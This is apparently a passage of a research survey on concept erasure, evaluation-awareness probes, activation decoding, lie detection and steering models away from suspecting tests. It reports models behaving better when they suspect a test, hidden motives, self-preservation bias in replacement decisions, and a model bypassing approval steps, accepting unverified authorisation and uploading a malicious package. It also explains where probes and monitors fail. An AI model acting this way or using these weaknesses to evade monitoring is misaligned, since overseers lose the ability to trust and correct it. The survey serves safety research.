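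The guarantee is about average loss, so a rule chosen by hand can still classify most points correctly. For example, the cut-off x + y > 1 classifies three of the four points correctly.

Real activations also contain patterns that linear probes miss. After nullspace projection had reduced the linear probe's accuracy to 49.3% on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' activations for photographs of faces. They measured how often a probe ranks a random photo with the attribute above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the photos used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photos. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photos.

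Nonlinear erasure tries to remove nonlinear traces of a concept as well as linear ones. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that after the best earlier methods were applied, gender or race could still be predicted from the activations with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, reduced this accuracy to chance by repeatedly adjusting the activations to make them less dependent on the concept, using a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships.

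Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do the same while losing less of the other information. They train one network to compress the activations and another to rebuild the originals from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network is given the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and the first network is penalized for including it. On the BERT biographies, this kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at 56%, close to chance. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% when it was given the professions and 56% when it wasn't.

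Neither method comes with a guarantee for the trained network. Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is perfect under ideal conditions, which real training may not reach. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear probe without doing damage, because activations could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing a concept does less harm to accuracy on other tasks in more capable models. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession when it was given the profession labels. The researchers think better models keep gender and profession more separate.

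### What a model does without the concept

A probe can show that a concept is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a concept by erasing it from the last layer and measuring how well the model still predicted masked words. Since any deletion does some harm, they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

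| Erased concept | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words guessed before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84% | 57% | 33% | 55% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 91% | 58% | 48% | 57% |
| Where a phrase starts | 86% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Grammatical relations | 71% | 57% | 5% | 5% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. Erasing them cut its accuracy at predicting words like "the" from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. A probe could read the starts of phrases about as easily as parts of speech, but erasing them made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy. A developer who erased a concept like that would find that the probe could no longer detect it, but the model would behave almost as before. The last row is inconclusive because the procedure removed so many directions that removing the same number at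 random did just as much harm.

Elazar and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at earlier layers and probed later ones. When the word was visible in BERT's input, erasing the information at any of the first seven of 12 layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When the word was hidden and they erased the information at the second layer, accuracy at later layers stayed between 33% and 42%, little better than always guessing the most common category.

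The later layers probably rebuilt the concept from the word's identity when that information was still available. For example, a layer with enough information to identify the word "ran" can recompute that it is a verb. But nullspace projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers may instead have converted a leftover nonlinear trace of the concept into a linear one. The experiment can't show which happened, much as tests of unlearning can't show whether a model recalled a fact or derived it again.

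Belrose and colleagues address this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They measured how many bits per byte of text a model needs to predict what comes next, where fewer is better. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, raised this from 0.69 to 1.73 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.62 to 1.96 in the 30-billion version. Erasing random directions changed nothing. A model that used no context would need 2.90, so scrubbing destroyed much of what the models had learned about language. Parts of speech are an extreme case, though, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

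### Proxies

A bank that deletes ethnicity from its loan applications usually keeps applicants' postcodes. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a model can infer ethnicity from postcode and treat applicants much as it did before. A feature that reveals a protected attribute in this way is called a proxy.

Karvonen and Marks tested a similar case in hiring. They took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Language models inferred race from these memberships and became biased, but their written reasoning gave neutral grounds for the decision.

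In the wider study, instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. With those details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. In open models, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This typically reduced the differences to under 1%, and also reduced the bias that came from candidates' universities. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for another.

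Editing activations worked here because it acted after the model had inferred race, which removing names from a CV can't do. However, the study measured hiring decisions, and equal decisions don't show that race could no longer be read from the activations.

Belrose and colleagues showed that gender bias can return after erasure. They measured how much a classifier's accuracy at identifying a profession differs between men and women in that profession. Erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women equal across all the biographies together. The averages can still differ among nurses alone, and a retrained classifier can use that difference.

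He and colleagues studied this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital might want to share an image model's activations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung is a strong proxy for a tube because it appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

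After LEACE, a linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, which passes the usual check. But much of the private information was still readable. Among images with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear probe scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. LEACE also did a lot of damage to the permitted task, reducing a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731.

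He and colleagues prove that no eraser can fully avoid this conflict. Suppose that an eraser hides the tube from linear probes within each diagnosis. The average activation then depends only on the diagnosis. Call it a for a collapsed lung and b otherwise:

average with a tube = 0.88a + 0.12b

average without a tube = 0.11a + 0.89b

difference = 0.77(a − b)

To hide the tube across all images as well, the difference must be zero, so a = b. But then no linear classifier can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital has to choose between hiding what the diagnosis already suggests about the tube and keeping the diagnosis usable.

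He and colleagues recommend the second option. Their version of LEACE equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. It restored the classifier's score to 0.865, but within each diagnosis the tube remained about as easy to detect from the activations as before, with a score of 0.767. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also still use it to guess whether a tube is present, as they could without the activations.

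### Concepts in image generators

Erasure is easier to check in image generators because people can look at the images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. Erasing a concept from such a model usually means editing its weights, though some methods change only the activations.

Erasure works well on ordinary tests, which normally prompt the model with the erased concept's name. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that erases up to 100 celebrities from a model in 4.3 seconds with little effect on other people's faces. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a model with "vehicle" erased should also fail to draw a car or a red car, but most evaluations don't check this.

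An image model that no longer draws a dog when prompted may have lost the ability, or the prompt may no longer trigger it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in at most 4.4% of images. When the researchers searched for inputs that would restore it, it appeared in 71% of images with the weakest method and under 1% with gradient ascent, which is also used in unlearning. But after gradient ascent, the model could draw unrelated concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 75% after the weakest method.

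Some methods that resisted these searches failed when the erased model was asked to finish an image that the original model had started. This is weaker evidence that the erased model retained the concept, because the unfinished image already contains some information about it.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded how the original model's activations respond to a concept, then added that response to the erased model's activations as it generated images. This brought bicycles back in every test image for four of the five erasure methods they could test, but it never restored Monet's style with any of the six methods tested. Objects and nudity came back most often, while most styles and copyrighted characters seldom did. Random changes of the same size rarely had any effect.

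The experiment shows that the erased model still had much of the mechanism for drawing a bicycle. It doesn't show that the model would draw one unaided, because the added signal came from the original model. Some of the images contained only a concept's texture or parts, which an automatic detector can mistake for the whole concept.

### When erasure is enough

Linear erasure suits cases where someone has identified the concept in advance and has labelled examples of it, and where a simple classifier will use the activations. A lender that scores applicants with a weighted sum of activations could use LEACE to give two ethnic groups almost the same average score, provided that new applicants resemble the labelled ones. If the lender also wanted equal treatment among people with the same income, it would have to equalise the averages within each income band.

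The remaining layers of a language model can compute much more than a weighted sum. If a developer labels some transcripts, finds a direction for "this is a test" and erases it at one layer, the clues remain in the prompt, and dozens of later layers can combine them again. Erasing the direction at every layer would make the concept harder to recover, and would probably harm performance less than erasing parts of speech, since few everyday tasks depend on the concept. But the model might still behave differently because a scenario looks artificial or a user seems oddly persistent, and the developer may have no labels for those ideas.

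The need for labeled examples also limits erasure of dangerous discoveries. If no model has yet reached a conclusion, nobody has examples of it to average.

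## How well can a probe tell that a model has reached a conclusion?

A developer needs labelled examples to build a probe, as they do for erasure. These examples are easy to write for a conclusion that models reach often, such as "I am being evaluated".

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole text. They then averaged the differences:

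v = average over the 16 pairs of [a(evaluator prompt) − a(user prompt)]

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for the prompt x, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Whatever the two prompts in a pair share, such as their topic, cancels out in the subtraction. The score measures how far a new prompt's activations extend in the direction that remains. (Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores fall as prompts become more test-like.)

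Suppose a model had only two activations and the average difference was v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt with activations (5, 5) would score (15 + 20)/5 = 7, and one with activations (2, 1) would score (6 + 4)/5 = 2. With a cut-off of 4, the probe would flag only the first.

The 16 evaluator prompts state outright that the model is talking to an evaluator. A developer who uses the probe to detect when a model infers this on its own assumes that the model represents the fact the same way whether it was told or worked it out.

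### Results from six models

Heidari and colleagues built such probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested the probes on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a probe scores a random MASK prompt as more test-like than a random WildChat prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

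At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5, so the signal is real. But an AUROC of 0.7 still means that the probe ranks three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples incorrectly.

Choosing which layer to probe is also hard. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rate real conversations as more test-like than tests. In the largest model, Nemotron, the signal at the last token appeared only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged the score over all tokens, Nemotron's middle layers separated tests from real conversations, but gave the real conversations higher scores. A developer who used one of these reversed layers without checking would build a mechanism that triggers mainly for ordinary users.

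The researchers then checked whether the probe predicts what a model writes. Each model gave three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being evaluated) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being evaluated). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and these ratings had an absolute value below 0.19 at every layer of every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For four of the six models, a random direction did better than the probe.

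The correlation could be weak for reasons other than models hiding their suspicions. All 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark, so a probe could separate tests from real conversations perfectly and still fail to predict which tests a model will remark on. Very few responses mentioned a test, which leaves little to correlate. The ratings also depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 found signs of evaluation awareness in more than half of the responses from the Olmo models that had been through further training. In most of these responses, the model was only reasoning about the role it had to play. The correlation was no better with that scale.

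Steering gave a clearer result. Heidari and colleagues added multiples of the probe's direction to the activations of four models as they wrote. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes wrote nothing. The direction can therefore affect what models write about tests. But the strongest pushes were as large as a typical activation vector, and pushes that large might make a model mention tests without changing what it concludes about its own situation.

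The Olmo team published its models at several stages of training, and the direction barely changed after the first round of training on example conversations. A probe that developers build at that stage would probably still work on the finished model.

### Tests and things that look like tests

Most benchmark questions look alike, so a probe can easily learn to recognize them by their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat prompts as examples of real use. Another model then rewrote real users' prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting users' prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than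 style.

Devbunova then trained a new probe on a mixture that also included rewritten user prompts and test material in a conversational format. The error rate on rewritten prompts fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe detected all of the conversational test material, while the old probe had detected none.

It is unclear how much the new probe learned about testing. The conversational test material consisted of opening lines from a collection of dialogues. These lines contain little to suggest a test, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise the collection.

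Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic, so format is unlikely to dominate the direction. This is a good defence of how they built the probe but a weaker one of how they tested it, because MASK and WildChat prompts differ in all three respects. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared a similar probe with simple rules. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Mathematics questions from real users still sometimes triggered the probe.

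The two groups' probes also gave different results on safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified as test-like 100% of prompts from an insider-trading scenario and 94% of those from a set about deliberately underperforming. Devbunova's probes classified none of the prompts from two standard sets of harmful requests as tests. This may be because a harmful request on its own looks more like a real user's message than a staged scenario does.

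A more basic reply is that format is evidence of a test. A person given a question with four options marked A to D would suspect an exam. If the Llama model drew the same inference from a rewritten user prompt, a probe for the belief "this is a test" should fire, and some of the 94.5% were correct detections of a mistaken belief. Devbunova's labels can't settle whether the model drew that inference, because they record where each prompt came from, and a probe for conclusions needs labels for what the model concluded.

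### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question, which someone has to choose in advance. Natural language autoencoders, the decoding method behind the readings of Mythos 5.1, don't need a question. The technical paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. A training step works like this:

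1. The model processes some text, and the researchers record its activations h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through for the Claude models in their main tests.
2. The verbalizer receives h in its prompt, in the place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only that description and outputs its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

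The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, since the error shows how each number should change. Words can't be adjusted gradually like numbers, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes descriptions, and training reinforces the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to h.

Without further training, copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both modules on summaries of the text that produced the activation. Another Claude model wrote these summaries and was instructed to focus on what a language model "must be thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

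They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss) / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gave a loss of 10 and the reconstructor's loss was 3, the FVE would be 0.7. The modules start at 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and finish at 0.6 to 0.8. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation is missing from the text, and that part could include a conclusion that matters for safety.

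The loss doesn't require the description to mean what it seems to mean, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code in which, say, the order of the bullet points carries the information. The researchers checked for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

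### Evidence of unspoken suspicion

The earlier figures for Claude's unspoken suspicion, such as 26% of problems on a programming benchmark, came from Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, the researchers decoded the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method counted two of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never voiced suspicion in seven of those 10.

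Nobody can observe what Claude concluded, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. They steered the model towards or away from "this is a test" on six evaluations, and the measured rate moved in the expected direction on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Devbunova's objection applies here too, because the rewriting changed the prompts' format as well as their realism.

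This is decent evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but it is little evidence about the absolute level. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, then with 50 descriptions per transcript the method would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

The decoded text can also miss a suspicion that Claude states openly. In one scenario, Claude learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The decoded text showed suspicion less often than Claude's own words did. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage in a long response. But even the tokens next to Claude's stated suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

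### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements, and more training didn't reduce the rate. When Claude processed a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the rhyme. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. However, they could check only claims that can be compared with the original text, which excludes claims about the model itself, such as "the model suspects a trap".

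The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could draw a conclusion that the model under study never reached. A simple probe hardly has this problem. Suppose the activations contain three clues that a scenario is artificial, but the model under study never puts them together. The verbalizer could combine them and write "this is a safety test", and the flag would then be based on the verbalizer's conclusion. The researchers accept that this could happen in principle.

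One way to check is to edit the decoded description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In a small experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than before, and more common than under random steering, so the description had evidently captured something the model was using. The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the effect didn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

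### Representing a proposition and believing it

A model can represent a claim without believing it, as it must when replying to someone who thinks the moon landing was faked. The same distinction applies to the two coding sessions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method counted. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, so the activations certainly contained the concept of a test, but probably not the conclusion "I am being tested".

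A second probe, trained to detect truth, could be used to check whether the model marks the proposition as true, but such probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes of this kind on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained on true and false statements about other subjects classified scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

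Another method needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, since if one is true the other is false. The probes found such a direction, but it mostly marked whether a sentence contained a negation, and the probes' accuracy was 50% to 57%.

Better training data would probably fix the problem with negation, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. Their deeper worry is that many properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. "True and easy to verify online" is one such property, and "commonly believed" comes close. A probe that had learned either of these would do well on the labelled statements but could fail on questions whose answers nobody knows, where a probe is most needed.

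Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

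Probes for evaluation awareness clearly meet the condition about information. The evidence that models use this information is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their Llama model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The probes apparently found directions that carry information about tests but that the model used little in this task. To meet the condition about being wrong, the pattern would have to appear when a model mistakes a real conversation for a test, which may well be what happens with Devbunova's rewritten prompts.

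Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold beliefs and hide them, and verified the beliefs in the models' chains of thought. On models that had merely been prompted to lie, four kinds of lie detector worked better as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, two kinds of activation probe and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the chain of thought, still averaged 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers. The comparison favoured the judge, because the verification had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

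Probes also have trouble with role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to distinguish true from false answers given by the same character. The right verdict isn't always obvious. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist for an hour and bases all its decisions on the conspiracy, then by the working definition it believes the conspiracy, at least for that hour.

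A model can also mislead without stating anything false, which leaves a detector of false statements with nothing to detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably mislead in this way.

### Rare conclusions

Suppose that all these problems were solved and a probe caught 95% of the conversations in which a model reached some dangerous conclusion, with false alarms in only 1% of the others. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains the conclusion, then a million conversations include 100 that do and 999,900 that don't. The probe flags 95 of the first group and 9,999 of the second:

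share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

About 1 flag in 106 is a real case. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to find the 95 real cases.

The same probe would be very useful when models often reach the conclusion. If a model suspected a test in 26% of conversations, 97% of the probe's flags would be correct. Such probes are therefore better for studying evaluations than for finding rare events among real users.

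At the lower rate, the probe would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half of its flags to be right. Existing probes fall far short of this. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 catches only about 6% of real cases when its false-alarm rate is 1%, and about 1 flag in 1,800 would be right.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer, human or AI, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The reviewer would then confirm about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms from the better probe's 10,094 flags, so 46% of the confirmed flags would be correct. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If both treat a multiple-choice layout as a sign of a test, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

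### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a layered system for monitoring models inside the company. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what happened, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The order makes sense because a linear probe needs only one multiplication per activation and can run on everything, while people can review very little.

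Natural language autoencoders can't replace the probe as the first check because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they decode. Decoding a whole transcript is impractical once it is longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, takes less compute. It needs only one fixed linear calculation per layer and is better at bringing out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But it gives only isolated words, so seeing the word "test" isn't enough to tell whether the model thinks it is being tested.

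How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what it triggers. Logging a conversation has almost no downside, so even a poor probe can help investigators decide where to look. Blocking requires much more accuracy. In the example above, it would cut off 9,999 harmless conversations in every million to stop 95. For a conclusion like "this is a test", blocking would also be pointless with real users, and the sensible response is to give less weight to the test result. Using flags as a training signal risks teaching the model to evade the detector.

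Decoded text has so far proved most useful in investigations, because an investigator can follow up a lead even if it is probably wrong. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an AI auditor look for it. Without seeing the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had decoded activations, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

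Many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Reading what models write, however, is becoming a less reliable alternative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge that did best in Cooney's comparison depended entirely on written reasoning, so it would probably do worse on models like these. Lindsey says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

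## What happens when a model is made to believe something its evidence contradicts?

A developer who has found the direction for "this is a test" in a model's activations can subtract it while the model runs. If this succeeds, the model treats the test as real use, even though the prompt still contains clues that the model is being tested. A developer can also train a false belief into a model's weights, for example that nobody monitors a certain file. Either way, the model has a belief that conflicts with other information in its weights or context.

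### Steering a model away from "this is a test"

Developers check whether their safety tests overstate how well a model behaves by suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model behaves well partly because of that suspicion, it should behave worse without it, and the difference shows how much to discount the original result.

The edit itself is simple:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt's activations are (5, 5), which extend 7 units along v. With α = 2, the edit changes them to (3.8, 3.4), which extend 5 units. Concept erasure would have removed all 7 units. Steering subtracts the same amount from every input, so activations that extend 1 unit along v end up at −1, which may be further from "test" than any real conversation.

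Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, using a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. They first trained it on documents saying that it uses type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not for real users, and that it treats a particular cue as a sure sign of an evaluation. They then trained it further, rewarding it for using type hints in evaluation settings. Steering made the model write code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained the cue. The researchers had computed the steering direction from the original model, before any of this training, so a developer could use the method without knowing about the hidden behaviour.

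This is good evidence that suppression can work, because Hua and colleagues knew how the model behaved when it thought it was deployed. Nobody knows this in advance for a commercial model. The researchers also deliberately tied the model's use of type hints to one belief, whereas a model's reasons for refusing a harmful request are probably more complicated.

### What suppression did to Claude

Anthropic has tried suppression on several of its own models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that model, misaligned behaviour rose under some of the interventions. The experiments use an automated audit in which an AI investigator puts the model through invented scenarios and a grader scores the transcripts.

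Anthropic computed three directions for Claude Mythos Preview, each from its own set of paired short descriptions. The first set contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. As a control, the researchers also steered the model with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

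Suppressing the three directions in an early version of the model made it talk less about tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase came from helping users with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Test awareness had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved, but it didn't account for most of the improvement over its predecessors.

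The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic used 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which models tend to remark on being in a test:

| Direction suppressed | Talk of being in a test | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rose |
| Being in a test rather than a conversation | No clear change | No clear change |
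| Five irrelevant directions | No consistent change | Rose by as much as the first direction, or less |

The direction most literally about being in a test had no effect the researchers could distinguish from noise. The one that worked came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, so subtracting it may have changed more than the model's belief about its situation. Some of the irrelevant directions also raised misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that almost any intervention of this kind makes the model a little less careful. The best reply is that only one direction both reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour.

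Anthropic also used a smaller push on Mythos 5, about 1% of a typical activation's length, compared with 10% for Mythos Preview. The weaker effects on Mythos 5 therefore don't show that it depended less on its suspicions.

Steering with a feature can also have effects that the feature's label doesn't suggest. In Mythos Preview, steering towards a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less for passwords it wasn't supposed to have, because the steering triggered alarm and refusal. Steering away from the feature also reduced the search, because the idea of searching never arose. The feature seems to carry both the idea of the act and disapproval of it. If a direction for tests similarly carries some general caution, suppressing it would make the model less careful whether or not it believed it was being tested.

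In Mythos 5, the largest increases were in accepting authorisation claims it couldn't verify and in getting round approval steps. In the transcripts where steering had the most effect, the model often still identified the problem in its chain of thought, then went ahead or left the problem out of its answer. For example, a model might write that it can't confirm that a user is an administrator, then grant the access anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness contributes more to acting on a concern than to noticing it.

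Anthropic has not published such an experiment for every model since. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, released between June and September 2026, it reports none in the system card sections on how far to trust the assessment. It relied instead on probes, decoded activations and the models' own ratings of how realistic a scenario seemed. These methods can show that a model suspects it is being tested, but not how differently it would behave if it didn't.

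### Suspicion can also make behaviour worse

To look for hidden bad behaviour, researchers usually suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic decoded activations from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and found cases where the model seemed to think that its environment was fake and that someone was checking whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In other cases, it seemed to think that the testers had given it an opening for an unauthorised action, and it took the action.

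A model might do this because a fake database has no customers, so deleting it harms nobody. Anthropic's newer audits therefore measure whether a model acts in seriously harmful ways after concluding that its situation isn't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less than Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while writing that it was in a simulation. For a model like Mythos 5, suppressing the belief that a situation isn't real might improve behaviour in some scenarios and worsen it in others, and averaging across scenarios could hide both effects.

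In a related study, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored higher on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Most of the models contradicted themselves in more than 40% of scenarios: they recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second. For example, a model might call a two-point improvement too small to justify the risk of switching, then call the same improvement a decisive advantage when it played the successor.

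The researchers then added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the instructions for two versions of one Qwen model. In the version that reasons before answering, the bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. In the version that doesn't, it barely changed, going from 76.6% to 78.7%. The reasoning version's drop of 13.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of its original score between runs, which was 14.9 points.

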